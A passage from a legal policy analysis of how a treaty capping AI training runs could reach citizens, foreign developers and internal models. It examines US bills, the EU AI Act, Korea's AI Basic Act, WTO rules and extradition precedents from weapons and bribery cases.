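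The bill covers more companies than section 744.6 does. Its definition of "United States person" includes any person or corporation that another US person controls. It uses the meaning of control from the American rules for reviewing foreign investment, where a dominant minority shareholding or a contract can be enough. A foreign subsidiary controlled by an American parent would itself have to obey the ban, even if the parent held half the votes or less.

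A single word can change whom such a definition covers. One line of the bill uses "and" to join a "protected individual" under immigration law, "wherever located or employed", to a lawful permanent resident. Protected individuals include refugees, but read literally, the line covers a refugee only if she is also a permanent resident. The word "or" would have covered both groups. Citizens and permanent residents appear elsewhere in the definition, so the slip would mostly affect refugees and people with asylum.

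The definition of the forbidden work is far too broad for a treaty. It treats as artificial intelligence any software that "uses computation as whole or part of a system to determine outcomes". An American statistician who wrote a program to manage hospital waiting lists in Hong Kong could be liable. Yet an American who trained a frontier model in the Gulf for a local firm would not be, because no Chinese organisation was involved.

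A company that broke the research ban would face a fine of up to $100 million, and an individual up to $1 million. Either would also lose federal contracts and grants. The bill would also ban trade in AI technology with China, and wilful violations of that ban would carry the penalties for export offences, including up to 20 years in prison. The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee, and it will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

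### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would come closer to a treaty's central prohibition. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes that "no person or entity may develop or deploy" superintelligent AI. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has staff and rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

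The bill as introduced covers more than the summary suggests. It would bar any person from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of six "precursor" traits, as Del Schlangen explained in a critique in Reason in November 2026. One trait is the ability to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Schlangen argued that the bill would outlaw systems the leading laboratories already have, going by the sponsors' own description of today's models.

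American courts presume that a federal statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. In *Kiobel v. Royal Dutch Petroleum* (2013), the Supreme Court observed that general words such as "any" do not overcome this presumption, so "any person or entity" may not cover Americans abroad. A prosecutor might still win, because courts have sometimes been more willing to apply criminal statutes to American citizens abroad, particularly for crimes against the government itself. The sponsors' summary does not mention Americans working in other countries, and Congress should not leave the question to the courts.

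The verb "fund" avoids part of the problem, because an investor who sends money from New York to a laboratory in C has acted in the United States. The bill is therefore better than Article IV of the MIRI draft at stopping investors, but it may be no better at stopping engineers who emigrate.

An individual could face up to 20 years in prison, which Bernie Sanders's Senate office compared with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Nuclear law is also a useful model for the missing wording on conduct abroad. The Atomic Energy Act forbids anyone to take part, without authorisation, in producing plutonium or enriched uranium "outside of the United States". A similar phrase would settle whether the AI rules apply abroad.

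Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which presumably means forced dissolution. An American court could dissolve an American company, but not one formed under C's law. At most, it could end that company's business in the United States.

Even with a clause on conduct abroad, the Act would not fully implement the MIRI draft. Its pause starts at ten times the draft's limit, so an American could train a model with 5 × 10^24 operations unless the model had one of the forbidden traits. The bill is also unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). In November, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against AI that builds better AI, and he thought it might win some Republican support.

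| | Section 744.6 | S.321 | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persons | Citizens, permanent residents, some refugees, American companies and their foreign branches, anyone in the US | Citizens, permanent residents, American companies and universities, and anyone they control | Any "person or entity" |
| Conduct | Supporting weapons programmes or military intelligence, including by training AI for them | AI research and development, and transfers of research | Developing, possessing, funding or deploying forbidden systems |
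| Place | Anywhere | In China, or anywhere if a Chinese organisation is involved | Not stated in the sponsors' summary |
| Maximum penalty | 20 years in prison and $1 million for wilful violations | Fines of $100 million for companies and $1 million for individuals for banned research | 20 years in prison for individuals, "corporate death penalty" for entities |
| Status | In force | Introduced January 2025 | Introduced September 2026 |

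### What a clear clause would state

A treaty could deal with most of these gaps in two sentences:

> Each State Party shall make it an offence for its nationals and permanent residents, and for companies incorporated or managed in its territory, to carry out, order, fund or supervise a training run above the limit in force under this treaty, or knowingly to assist one. The offence shall apply to conduct anywhere in the world, including in a non-party state whose law permits the run. It is not an offence to take part in a run that the treaty body has authorised.

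The list of persons should name companies and human beings separately, to avoid disputes over what "entity" means. Whether to include permanent residents is a harder choice. The American rules include them, but a state has a weaker claim under international law over a foreigner who has left the country. The treaty could limit the duty to people who still have the right to live in the state, and let each party decide whether to go further. The parent company's duty to control its subsidiaries needs its own clause.

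The forbidden acts include ordering and funding, which Article IV of the MIRI draft omits, but exclude possession and ordinary use. A state may ban possession and use at home, but it would struggle to justify punishing its citizens for either when they are abroad.

The clause also needs a mental element, meaning what the accused must have known or intended. Schlangen objects that the criminal penalties in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act extend to reckless violations. Recklessness is a fair standard for the executive who decides how large a run will be, but it is too harsh for a technician who maintains a few racks of chips and cannot tell how large the run is. The offence of assistance should require knowledge, which a statute could define to include deliberate avoidance of the facts.

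Article II of the MIRI draft has no rule for adding up separate runs on the same model. Suppose an engineer trains a model with 9 × 10^23 operations in C and then post-trains it ten times in other countries outside the treaty, using 9 × 10^22 operations each time. Each run is below its limit, but the total is 1.8 × 10^24 operations. For the limits to be effective for people who move between countries, the clause should count all the training a model has received.

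Criminal law also requires fair notice. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body could lower the limits immediately for thirty days, without first getting the governing council's approval. If a national statute adopted the new limits automatically, a citizen abroad could become a criminal by continuing a run that was legal the day before. The statute should apply a lower limit only after it is published, and give people already doing a run above that limit a short, fixed time to stop.

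Finally, parliaments should not copy the draft's presumption that unauthorised development above the limits has the aim of creating superintelligence. The presumption prevents arguments between governments about intentions, but in a criminal trial it would make the accused prove her innocence on the most serious part of the charge. A court in another country might refuse to extradite her for that reason. The offence in the clause above does not need the presumption, because the prosecutor has to prove only the size of the run, the accused's part in it and what she knew.

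## Foreign developers that serve the domestic market

A clause on nationals, residents and domestic companies does not cover a developer with no such tie to any State Party. If citizens of state C, which is not a party, found a company there and train its models on chips in C, state A's nationality clause does not apply to them, even if half their customers live in A. Market-based jurisdiction fills part of this gap by applying a state's law when someone supplies or uses the product on its territory, whatever the supplier's nationality.

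A citizen remains subject to her state's law wherever she goes, but a foreign developer can escape that law by leaving the state's market. The state also claims less power over the developer than over a citizen. If state A forbids the sale of a model because its developer trained it above the treaty limit in state C, A is regulating a sale in its own territory. The developer may still train whatever C allows and sell it elsewhere. A would claim much more power if it fined or imprisoned people in C for the training itself.

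### Sales and outputs under the EU AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act has the most detailed rules of this kind. Article 2 applies the Act to any provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the Union market, wherever the provider is based. A provider is whoever develops or commissions the product and supplies it under their own name. The Act can cover free products, such as a chatbot with no subscription fee.

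Article 2(1)(c) also covers companies abroad whose systems never enter the EU, if the output "is used in the Union". William Fry's *A Practical Guide to the Extraterritorial Reach of the AI Act* traces this rule to Recital 22, which concerns European businesses that contract work to an operator in a third country. Without the rule, a bank in Paris could avoid the Act by paying a firm in C to score its loan applicants on a system that stayed in C. Recital 22 refers to output intended for use in the Union, but the article does not mention intent. A firm in C might therefore come under the Act because a client forwarded its report to Paris.

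The rule on outputs mentions AI systems but not models. A model is the trained network, while a system adds the software and tools through which people use it. A treaty limit on training runs would apply to models, and Article 2(1)(a) applies to a model only once its provider places it on the Union market.

The EU's Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the duties for many high-risk systems, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows no change to the wording of Article 2(1)(a). The Omnibus also gave the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for general-purpose models, sole responsibility for systems that a developer builds on its own model, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains. A foreign developer that sells a chatbot based on its own model will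 therefore deal mainly with one regulator instead of 27 national ones.

Regulators also need a local contact. Under Article 54 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, a developer from a third country must appoint a representative in the EU before it places a general-purpose model on the market. The representative keeps the technical documentation for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If the developer breaks the rules, the representative must end the arrangement and inform the AI Office, according to a summary of the article by the EU AI Act website. This warns the regulator but also removes its local contact just when a dispute begins. Developers of free, open-source models need no representative unless the model poses systemic risk, the Act's term for dangers from the most capable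 models.

The EU AI Act requires documentation, a copyright policy and, for the most capable models, risk management. It does not cap training, so drafters could copy its reach over foreign developers but would have to write the treaty's central prohibition themselves. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that 17 of the 20 jurisdictions define the class of models they regulate, but 15 of those rely on a written description or on the kind of content a model produces. The other two, the EU and South Korea, use a property of the model itself together with a numerical threshold. Most of the other jurisdictions would need new definitions before they could apply a training limit to foreign suppliers.

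### Effects on users and markets in South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its Enforcement Decree took effect on 22 January 2026. The Act applies to AI systems abroad if they affect users or markets in Korea, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). This test is broader than the EU's rule on placing a product on the market, because it depends on effects and does not require a sale. Its scope is also less certain. For example, a foreign firm that used a private model to undercut Korean manufacturers would affect a Korean market, but parliament probably did not have such a case in mind.

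A foreign AI business with no office in Korea must appoint a local agent if it passes any of three thresholds. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* lists them as annual revenue above 1 trillion won (about $750 million), AI revenue above 10 billion won, or more than a million users in Korea. The final decree also refers to operators that the ministry has fined for ignoring a suspension or corrective order, according to Chambers' *Recent Regulatory Trends in AI Industry*. Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* lists OpenAI and Google as likely to need an agent.

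The article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, criticised the thresholds for sparing all but the largest foreign firms. For an AI treaty, the more serious problem is that the thresholds measure the size of the business, not the model. A laboratory in C with little revenue and 50,000 Korean users would not need a representative, however large its training runs. A treaty should require one from any developer that offers a model trained above a reporting threshold.

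The penalties are also small. A business that breaks the rules on high-impact AI can be fined only if it then ignores a corrective order, and the maximum fine is 30 million won, according to Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026). That is 0.003% of the revenue at which a foreign company needs an agent. MLex reported that the government has promised a grace period of at least a year for investigations and fines, so Korea is unlikely to have much of an enforcement record before 2027. The law may still influence careful companies. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* advises American exporters to check compliance before launching a product in Korea.

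### The dispute over copyright and training abroad

A treaty limit would require a state to examine how a model sold in its market was trained. Copyright lawyers have argued for several years about whether laws that apply because of a domestic sale can also cover training.

Copyright is territorial, so each country's law normally governs only copying that happens there. EAPIL's *Which Country's Copyright Law Governs the Training and Development of Generative AI* (2025) explains that under the EU's Rome II Regulation, which determines whose law applies to cross-border claims, the law of the country where the training took place applies. A developer can therefore copy books and pictures in a country with lenient rules, finish the model there and offer it in countries where the same training would have been illegal. *Location Is All You Need* describes this as a loophole that EU legislators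 were the first to address.

Article 53(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Recital 106, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, extends that duty to any provider on the Union market, "regardless of the jurisdiction" in which the training took place. The stated aim is to prevent providers from gaining a competitive advantage in Europe by applying lower copyright standards elsewhere.

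Bristows' *Training AI models and extraterritorial application of copyright rules* objects that the article itself does not mention training abroad and that a recital is not binding. The law firm thinks EU copyright law probably cannot apply outside the EU, though a code of practice could achieve some of the same effect indirectly. Quintais (2025), in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, relates the uncertainty to a clash between copyright law, which regulates training where it happens, and the AI Act, which regulates any model that a provider makes available in the EU. Recital 106 is less strange on a product-safety view, which Quintais had discussed in Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality*, because a state that bans the sale of unsafe toys may refuse an unsafe foreign toy without claiming to govern the factory that made it.

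The analogy is imperfect, because an inspector can test a toy for lead, but nobody can tell from a finished model exactly which books its developer copied. A limit on training computation would raise the same difficulty. A regulator would need the developer's records or access to the data centre, and if C refused to help, A might have to bar the model because its developer could not prove compliance.

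Britain has so far declined to follow the EU. In *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), the High Court held that the weights of a model trained abroad, the numbers set during training, did not store copies of Getty's pictures. The case is under appeal. A House of Lords committee has since considered whether British licensing rules could apply to such models, according to Mondaq's *House of Lords Committee endorses licensing-first approach to AI and copyright*. Some respondents to a government consultation wanted UK law to cover models trained overseas. The government made no such change in its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and promised only to keep monitoring developments and court rulings abroad.

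In *Against Extraterritorial Reach*, the legal scholar Noam Shemtov (2026) argues that applying UK copyright rules to AI training abroad would fit badly with international law and with the territorial nature of copyright. He considers the EU's approach legally uncertain and doubts that it will achieve its aims. He also expects extending UK rules abroad to discourage investment in Britain and restrict access to advanced AI.

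His legal argument is weaker against a treaty limit on training. An author has separate rights in each country, so copying a British novel in C may not infringe her British copyright. A dangerous model trained in C, however, could harm people in Britain directly, so Britain has a stronger interest in the training itself. His point about the EU's legal foundations also gives treaty negotiators a good reason to put any rule on foreign training in a binding article.

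The economic argument is harder to dismiss. A ban on models trained above the limit is meant to restrict access to those models, but a cautious developer might also withhold a lawful model to avoid opening its training records to foreign officials. Customers in A would then lose a product that the treaty allows.

### Whether a treaty should require this reach

States can regulate foreign suppliers without a treaty, as the EU and Korea already do. A treaty clause would require every party to do so. Without that clause, a foreign developer could sell a forbidden model in the party with the weakest statute, and customers elsewhere could use it over the internet.

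Developers in treaty countries could fairly complain about such sales, because they would have to obey the limit while a foreign rival sold a more capable model to the same customers. Their governments would then face pressure to relax the rules. Recital 106 rests on the same concern for equal treatment. This argument is probably the easiest for legislators to accept, since it appeals to domestic companies as well as to people worried about safety.

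A market clause also gives the parties some influence over developers in states that never joined, depending on how much those developers would lose without access to the market. A laboratory in C that earns most of its income in the treaty states may obey the limit everywhere, because training a separate model for each market would be expensive. One that mainly serves C's large population can give up its sales in the treaty states. A developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download may have no sales to lose, and the parties can hardly recall the files afterwards.

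Governments could also use the clause for purposes that have little to do with safety. If a treaty established that market access may depend on conduct abroad, a government might use the same principle to demand censorship or domestic data storage. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* accepts that frontier AI rules must cover foreign entities but warns Britain against extending its power too far abroad. It recommends a system in which evaluators and regulators give one another safety assurances. This would reduce the need for foreign developers to satisfy each country separately, but only if regulators trust each other.

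The clause could be fairly narrow. Each party would prohibit anyone, domestic or foreign, from supplying on its territory a model trained above the limit in any country. The penalty would be for the supply, not the foreign training. A state that wanted to prosecute foreigners for training abroad would need another legal basis. The clause would give governments less jurisdiction than some could claim under the protective principle, but other states would have less reason to object or retaliate.

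### Certifying the developer's home state

Under a market clause, regulators must check each developer. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an international body check countries instead. This International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify states that had adopted them in law and could enforce them. One possible standard would require each state to license the development of models trained with more than a set number of operations, such as 10^24, the firms that train those models, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.

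Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains contained AI from uncertified states. They could also refuse to sell those states AI chips and other inputs. A developer in C would lose customers in A because C had failed to regulate it, even if the developer had behaved well. These restrictions are meant to lead companies in C to press their government to meet the standard.

Trager and colleagues took the idea from aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering. The Financial Action Task Force sets standards against money laundering and publishes lists of countries with weak controls. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. Nationality clauses under the Chemical Weapons Convention spread far more slowly in those years. The two measures differ too much for a close comparison, but the contrast suggests that governments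 legislate faster when delay costs them business. It does not show that the laws worked, and Trager and colleagues acknowledge that trends in money laundering are hard to assess.

To discourage states from leaving enforcement to others, the system could also require each certified state to ban trade with uncertified states in its own law. If A continued to buy AI services from C, A would risk losing its certificate and, with it, access to every other certified market. This rule makes enforcement the default, but it also makes the system fragile, and Trager and colleagues warn that the departure of one important state could set off a series of others.

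The proposal also has practical problems. Customs officers can stop a shipment of chips but not a connection to a server in C, and Trager and colleagues accept that export controls would have to change to deal with software. Supply chains are a bigger difficulty. If engineers in C used an uncertified model for a week while designing a car, a strict reading would bar the car from A. As more people use AI at work, such a rule could cover most of an uncertified country's exports. A workable version would probably have to start with AI services and a short list of products in which AI is central.

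Poorer states could find it hard to build a competent regulator. The proposed organisation could monitor companies for them if they asked, though each state would remain responsible for penalties. That would help a small country keep its access to foreign markets without hiring specialists it cannot afford.

### The limits set by world trade rules

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have promised not to discriminate arbitrarily against one another's products. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade covers goods, and the General Agreement on Trade in Services covers services, which would include most AI that customers use online. Trager and colleagues assume that existing commitments extend to AI, though this is debatable.

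Both agreements allow measures necessary to protect human life or health. To decide whether a measure is necessary, WTO panels consider:

- how important the aim is;
- how much the measure contributes to it;
- how far the measure restricts trade;
- whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available.

Trager and colleagues expect the first factor to favour AI controls because the potential harm is so great. The results on contribution and alternatives would depend on how the controls are designed. They think a scheme that follows international standards would probably pass if it reduces the danger.

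That may be too optimistic for a ban on whole countries. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled on a similar American scheme, which banned shrimp from countries the United States had not certified as protecting sea turtles. The judges accepted the aim but found the scheme discriminatory, because it required other governments to adopt essentially the American programme and excluded even shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets if they came from uncertified countries. The United States then began to accept programmes of comparable effectiveness, and the revised scheme survived a challenge in 2001.

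An AI certification scheme could be designed to avoid both faults. Trager and colleagues would let governments choose how to meet the standards. Their plan would be easier to defend if a developer in an uncertified state could also apply for approval on its own, by opening its records and data centres to inspectors. If C forbade such inspections, A could argue more confidently that it had no milder alternative.

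Equal treatment of domestic and foreign companies also matters. In 2005 the WTO Appellate Body accepted that American bans on online gambling protected public morals, but the United States could not show that it applied them equally to domestic companies taking bets on horse races. If A barred foreign models above the limit while granting exemptions to its own developers, it could lose for the same reason. A ban on supplying models above the limit, wherever they come from, is easier to defend than a ban on everything from C.

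States might prefer to rely on the security exceptions, which allow a government to take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security. But in 2019 a WTO panel ruled, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, that it could review whether the conditions for using the exception existed, even though the wording seems to leave the decision to the government concerned. One of those conditions is an emergency in international relations, which a government might have trouble proving if the only threat was a commercial training run in a friendly country.

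A separate agreement on technical barriers to trade gives weight to international standards, so standards from the proposed organisation would help. But that agreement covers goods and not services, so the standards would help with a robot that has a built-in model but not with a subscription to the same model over the internet.

### Models that never reach the market

Suppose the company in C trains a model far above the treaty limit and lets only its own staff use it. It sells nothing in A that was made with the model, so A has no sale to forbid. Yet the model might be the most dangerous in the world. Companies have good commercial reasons to keep their best models to themselves for a while, especially if the models can help build better ones. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, as Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*.

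Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, apart from tests in real-world conditions. The exclusion normally covers training. If the developer later sells the model in Europe, it must manage systemic risks over the model's whole life, including development. If it never sells or uses the model there, it does not have these duties.

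Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers models that a developer uses internally in Europe. Pistillo considers the question open but finds several arguments for applying the Act. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for the provider's "own use in the Union", so a coding assistant for staff in a Paris office could qualify. The rule on outputs might apply if a system in C did research that the Paris staff then used. The Act does not mention putting *models* into service, but under Recital 97, a developer that builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service has placed the model on the market.

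The same recital also supports the opposite conclusion, because it exempts a developer's own model if the developer uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The exemption would probably cover a model that checks expense claims but not one that writes much of the code for the developer's next commercial product. The developer could still argue that the second model is not essential, since human programmers might have done the same work.

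Article 2(6) also exempts systems and models made and used solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads this exemption narrowly, drawing on the EU's chemicals law, which separates laboratory-scale science from research aimed at products. That reading would exempt a small model that researchers train to study deception, but not one that makes a company's training runs more efficient. The boundary is uncertain because a discovery in basic research may end up in the next product.

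Even if a court accepted all of Pistillo's arguments, the Act would still require some use or output in the EU. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, found three ways internal systems can escape American and European rules. The scope of the rules can be unclear, regulators tend to assess a system at one moment although the developer keeps changing it, and regulators often lack the information to know that an internal system exists. The last problem would be worse for a regulator in A whose only source of information was a company in C.

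The table shows how far each approach would extend if A adopted it. The company, its owners and its chips are all in C, which is outside the treaty and uncertified.

| What the company does with the model | EU wording | Korean wording | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells access to customers in A | Applies | Applies | A bars the service |
| Uses it in C to write reports for clients in A | Applies to the system | Probably applies | A bars the reports, if it can trace the AI |
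| Lets its own staff use it, including some in A | Arguable | Unclear | No product to bar, but A can refuse to sell chips to C |
| Lets only its staff in C use it | Does not apply | Does not apply unless it affects A's market | No product to bar, but A can refuse to sell chips to C |

Certification would work better if C wanted a certificate, because C's own regulator would then have to license large training runs, including those for models the developer planned to use only internally. However, Trager and colleagues' plan covers only civilian AI, so a military laboratory could train in secret without affecting its country's certificate. Article 2(3) of the EU's Act likewise excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes.

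A market clause could cover some internal models if it set conditions on the developer as well as the product. Before selling any model in A, even a small one, a developer would have to disclose every training run above a reporting threshold by its corporate group and show that none had exceeded the treaty limit. A company could no longer sell an older model in A while secretly training a forbidden one in C. This condition would be harder to defend under trade rules, because the model on sale might be harmless. In response, A could argue that income from that model pays for the dangerous one.

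Conditions on market access cannot affect a laboratory that sells nothing in the treaty states, such as one that is funded by a government or uses its own model to trade shares for income. For such a laboratory, the parties would have to rely on restricting its chip supply, applying the nationality clause to any of their citizens who work there, and persuading C to act.

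## Enforcing the law against people and firms abroad

State A's police cannot arrest anyone or seize a computer in state C without C's consent, so A has to enforce its ban on large training runs mostly at home, or ask other governments for help. How well this works depends on who broke the law. Suppose a developer with its head office in A trains a model above the treaty limit at a branch in C, and an engineer who emigrated from A helps a local firm in C do the same. A can enforce the ban against the developer through its bank accounts, buildings and directors in A, but the engineer may have nothing left there except family.

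### Finding out about the run

A training run of 10^24 operations, the limit in the MIRI draft, can be done in an inconspicuous building. An Nvidia H100, a chip that many developers have used for training, can perform about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of that speed, a realistic average, 1,000 of these chips would finish the run in 29 days and draw roughly 1.5 megawatts. Satellite images can show the large campuses where companies train their biggest models, but a hall of this size looks like any other small data centre.

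A is more likely to learn of such a run from documents and people. The developer's head office probably approved the budget and employs people who know what the money was for. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of what it collects when their information leads to penalties above $1 million, and A could offer similar rewards. The engineer's employer keeps its records in C, so A might learn of her work only from an intelligence agency, a chip supplier or a colleague who returns to A.

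If C is a State Party, its regulator should be monitoring large data centres, and the treaty could require it to tell A when A's citizens take part in a suspicious run. If C is not a party, it has no reason to monitor them. A's intelligence agencies may still discover what happened, but they may refuse to reveal their source in court, leaving the prosecutor without evidence.

### Collecting evidence

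States usually obtain evidence from each other through mutual legal assistance. Under a treaty, A's justice ministry asks C's to question a witness, search an office or copy a computer's records, and C's authorities do the work under their own law. This is slow even between friendly governments. In 2013, a review group that President Obama appointed reported that the United States took about ten months on average to answer such requests. A developer could finish the 29-day run many times in that period.

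A can get some of the evidence at home. Its courts can order the developer to hand over documents it controls, even if they are stored on a server in C, though a blocking statute in C might forbid the handover. Since 2018, the American CLOUD Act has expressly required communications and cloud companies under US jurisdiction to produce customers' data wherever they keep it. An order like this is no use against the engineer, whose records belong to a foreign employer.

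Nationality can also help a state compel testimony from witnesses abroad. In the 1920s Harry Blackmer, an American oil executive living in France, ignored orders to come home and testify in trials over the Teapot Dome bribery scandal. A court fined him $60,000 for contempt and ordered officials to take the money from his property in the United States. The Supreme Court upheld the fines in 1932 because, as a citizen, he still had a duty to return and testify. The government collected the money, but Blackmer stayed abroad for years and it did not get his testimony.

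Payment records may not prove that a run was too large. Suppose A's prosecutor finds an invoice showing that the developer rented 1,000 H100s for 29 days. If the limit is 10^24 operations, the run was legal if the chips worked at 30% of full speed (about 7.5 × 10^23 operations) but illegal if they worked at 50% (1.25 × 10^24). The invoice could prove a run far above the limit, but for one near it the prosecutor would need the data centre's logs. C can seize them if it is a party to the treaty. Otherwise, A could still convict the developer of a lesser offence, such as failing to keep and report its own logs.

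### Getting hold of the suspect

To bring the engineer home against her will, A must ask C to extradite her. Most extradition treaties require the conduct to be a crime in both states (dual criminality), commonly one punishable by at least a year in prison in each. The request therefore fails unless C has also banned such runs, as it would have to if it joined the treaty.

Extradition law can also hinder the enforcement of nationality clauses. Under Article 7 of the European Convention on Extradition, a state may refuse to extradite someone for a crime committed outside the requesting state if its own law would not let it prosecute the same kind of crime committed outside its territory. Suppose the engineer travels from C to B, a State Party that has banned large training runs at home but not by its citizens abroad. B could refuse A's request on that ground. This could happen often under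 an AI treaty with a record similar to that of the Chemical Weapons Convention, where about a third of the parties have not reported a full clause on nationals abroad.

Many states, including Brazil, China and Russia, also refuse to extradite their own citizens, with few exceptions. If the engineer acquired C's citizenship, C might decline to send her to A even if it were a party to the treaty and agreed that she had broken the law.

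Many treaties deal with this problem through a duty to extradite or prosecute. Under the 1970 Hague convention on aircraft hijacking, a state that finds a suspect on its territory and does not extradite him must submit the case to its own prosecutors "without exception whatsoever". The Convention against Torture contains a similar duty, which Belgium invoked against Senegal over Hissène Habré, the former president of Chad. Habré had lived in Senegal since 1990. After Belgium had pressed the case for years, the International Court of Justice ordered Senegal in 2012 to submit it for prosecution without further delay if it did not extradite him. A special court in Dakar convicted him in 2016.

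Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention imposes no such duty. An AI treaty should include one, and a rule that lets each party try foreigners it finds on its territory and does not extradite. Without that rule, B's courts might lack jurisdiction over the engineer even if B were willing to prosecute her.

None of this binds C if it stays outside the treaty. A can cancel the engineer's passport and ask Interpol, the international police organisation, to circulate a request for her arrest. She would then be fairly safe in C, but would risk arrest whenever she visited a country willing to extradite her. A could also try her in her absence, if its law allows that. The Netherlands did this in 1983 with Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had worked for a Dutch nuclear contractor, and sentenced him to four years in prison for seeking secret information. An appeal court overturned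 the conviction because the authorities had not properly served the summons on him.

### What happened to weapons suppliers

In the 1980s, the Dutch trader Frans van Anraat sold Iraq thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas. Italian police arrested him in 1989 at the request of the United States, but after his release he fled to Iraq and lived there until the invasion of 2003. He then returned to the Netherlands, where police arrested him in December 2004.

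The prosecutors had to rely on older law rather than a chemical weapons statute, because Van Anraat had stopped supplying Iraq years before the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature. A later human rights ruling, published on Lexploria, shows that the relevant charges combined section 8 of the Dutch War Crimes Act, which punishes violations of the laws and customs of war, with Article 48 of the Criminal Code, which covers people who help others commit a crime. According to the International Crimes Database's *Public Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat*, the District Court in The Hague acquitted him in December 2005 of complicity in genocide but sentenced him to 15 years for complicity in war crimes.

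In May 2007 the Dutch appeal court again acquitted Van Anraat of aiding genocide but convicted him over the gas attacks on Kurds in Halabja and elsewhere, as the European Court of Human Rights recounts in *Van Anraat v. the Netherlands*. His knowledge was central to the conviction, according to *Genocide v. war crimes in the Van Anraat appeal* (2008). The appeal court raised his sentence to 17 years, and the Supreme Court cut it by six months in 2009 because the proceedings had lasted so long. In 2010 the European Court rejected his challenge to the Dutch courts' jurisdiction.

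Van Anraat's convictions did not depend on his nationality. In the *Kouwenhoven* case, which concerned a Dutch timber trader in Liberia, a Dutch court explained that section 8 gives universal jurisdiction over war crimes. The Netherlands could therefore have tried a foreigner for what van Anraat did. His Dutch citizenship mattered mainly because it gave him a country to return to. A prosecutor enforcing an AI law could not rely on universal jurisdiction, so the case would have to rest on the nationality clause.

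The charges against Guus Kouwenhoven under the Dutch Sanctions Act are a closer precedent. The court held that the act applied to his conduct abroad because he was Dutch, even if that conduct was legal where it took place. An engineer who trained a model legally in C would be in the same position. But Kouwenhoven had gone to South Africa by the time the court sentenced him to 19 years in 2017. A magistrate in Cape Town refused to extradite him in 2020 because the crimes had not taken place on Dutch territory, and prosecutors had to appeal.

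The Dutch authorities had enough time to pursue van Anraat, whom they convicted about 17 years after his last deliveries. If an AI statute had a five-year limitation period that kept running while the suspect was abroad, an engineer could avoid prosecution by staying in C until it expired. The period should be long, or stop running while the authorities cannot reach her.

Khan's later career shows how unevenly states treat people who took part in the same scheme. After he returned to Pakistan, he built a network, with suppliers in Europe, Africa and Asia, that sold equipment and designs for enriching uranium to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The network collapsed after October 2003, when Western governments diverted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya.

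| Person | Where the authorities dealt with him | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A.Q. Khan, Pakistani | Pakistan | Pardon in 2004, house arrest until 2009 |
| B.S.A. Tahir, Sri Lankan | Malaysia | Detention without trial from 2004 to 2008 |
| Gerhard Wisser, German | South Africa | Guilty plea in 2007, 18-year suspended sentence |
| Gotthard Lerch, German | Germany, after extradition from Switzerland | Conviction in 2008, sentence of five and a half years |
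| Friedrich, Marco and Urs Tinner, Swiss | Switzerland | Convictions in 2012, no prison beyond time already served |

Pakistan had never joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it did not let foreign investigators question Khan. The other four states, all parties to the treaty, did more, but the sentences were mostly light given that those convicted had helped spread the means to make nuclear weapons. Secrecy was part of the reason. Lerch's first trial collapsed in 2006 in a dispute over evidence that prosecutors had not given the defence, and the Swiss government destroyed many of the Tinner files, saying that it had to keep weapon designs from spreading. Trials over training runs could face the same difficulty, because evidence about a forbidden model might help someone else build one.

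### How often states punish foreign bribery

Weapons cases are rare, so foreign bribery cases give a better idea of how states enforce such laws over time. By the end of 2024, the 46 parties to the OECD's bribery convention had punished at least 752 individuals and 315 companies in criminal proceedings, according to the OECD's *5 key data insights* (2026). They had imposed another 201 administrative or civil sanctions. Sixteen of the parties had never reported any sanction.

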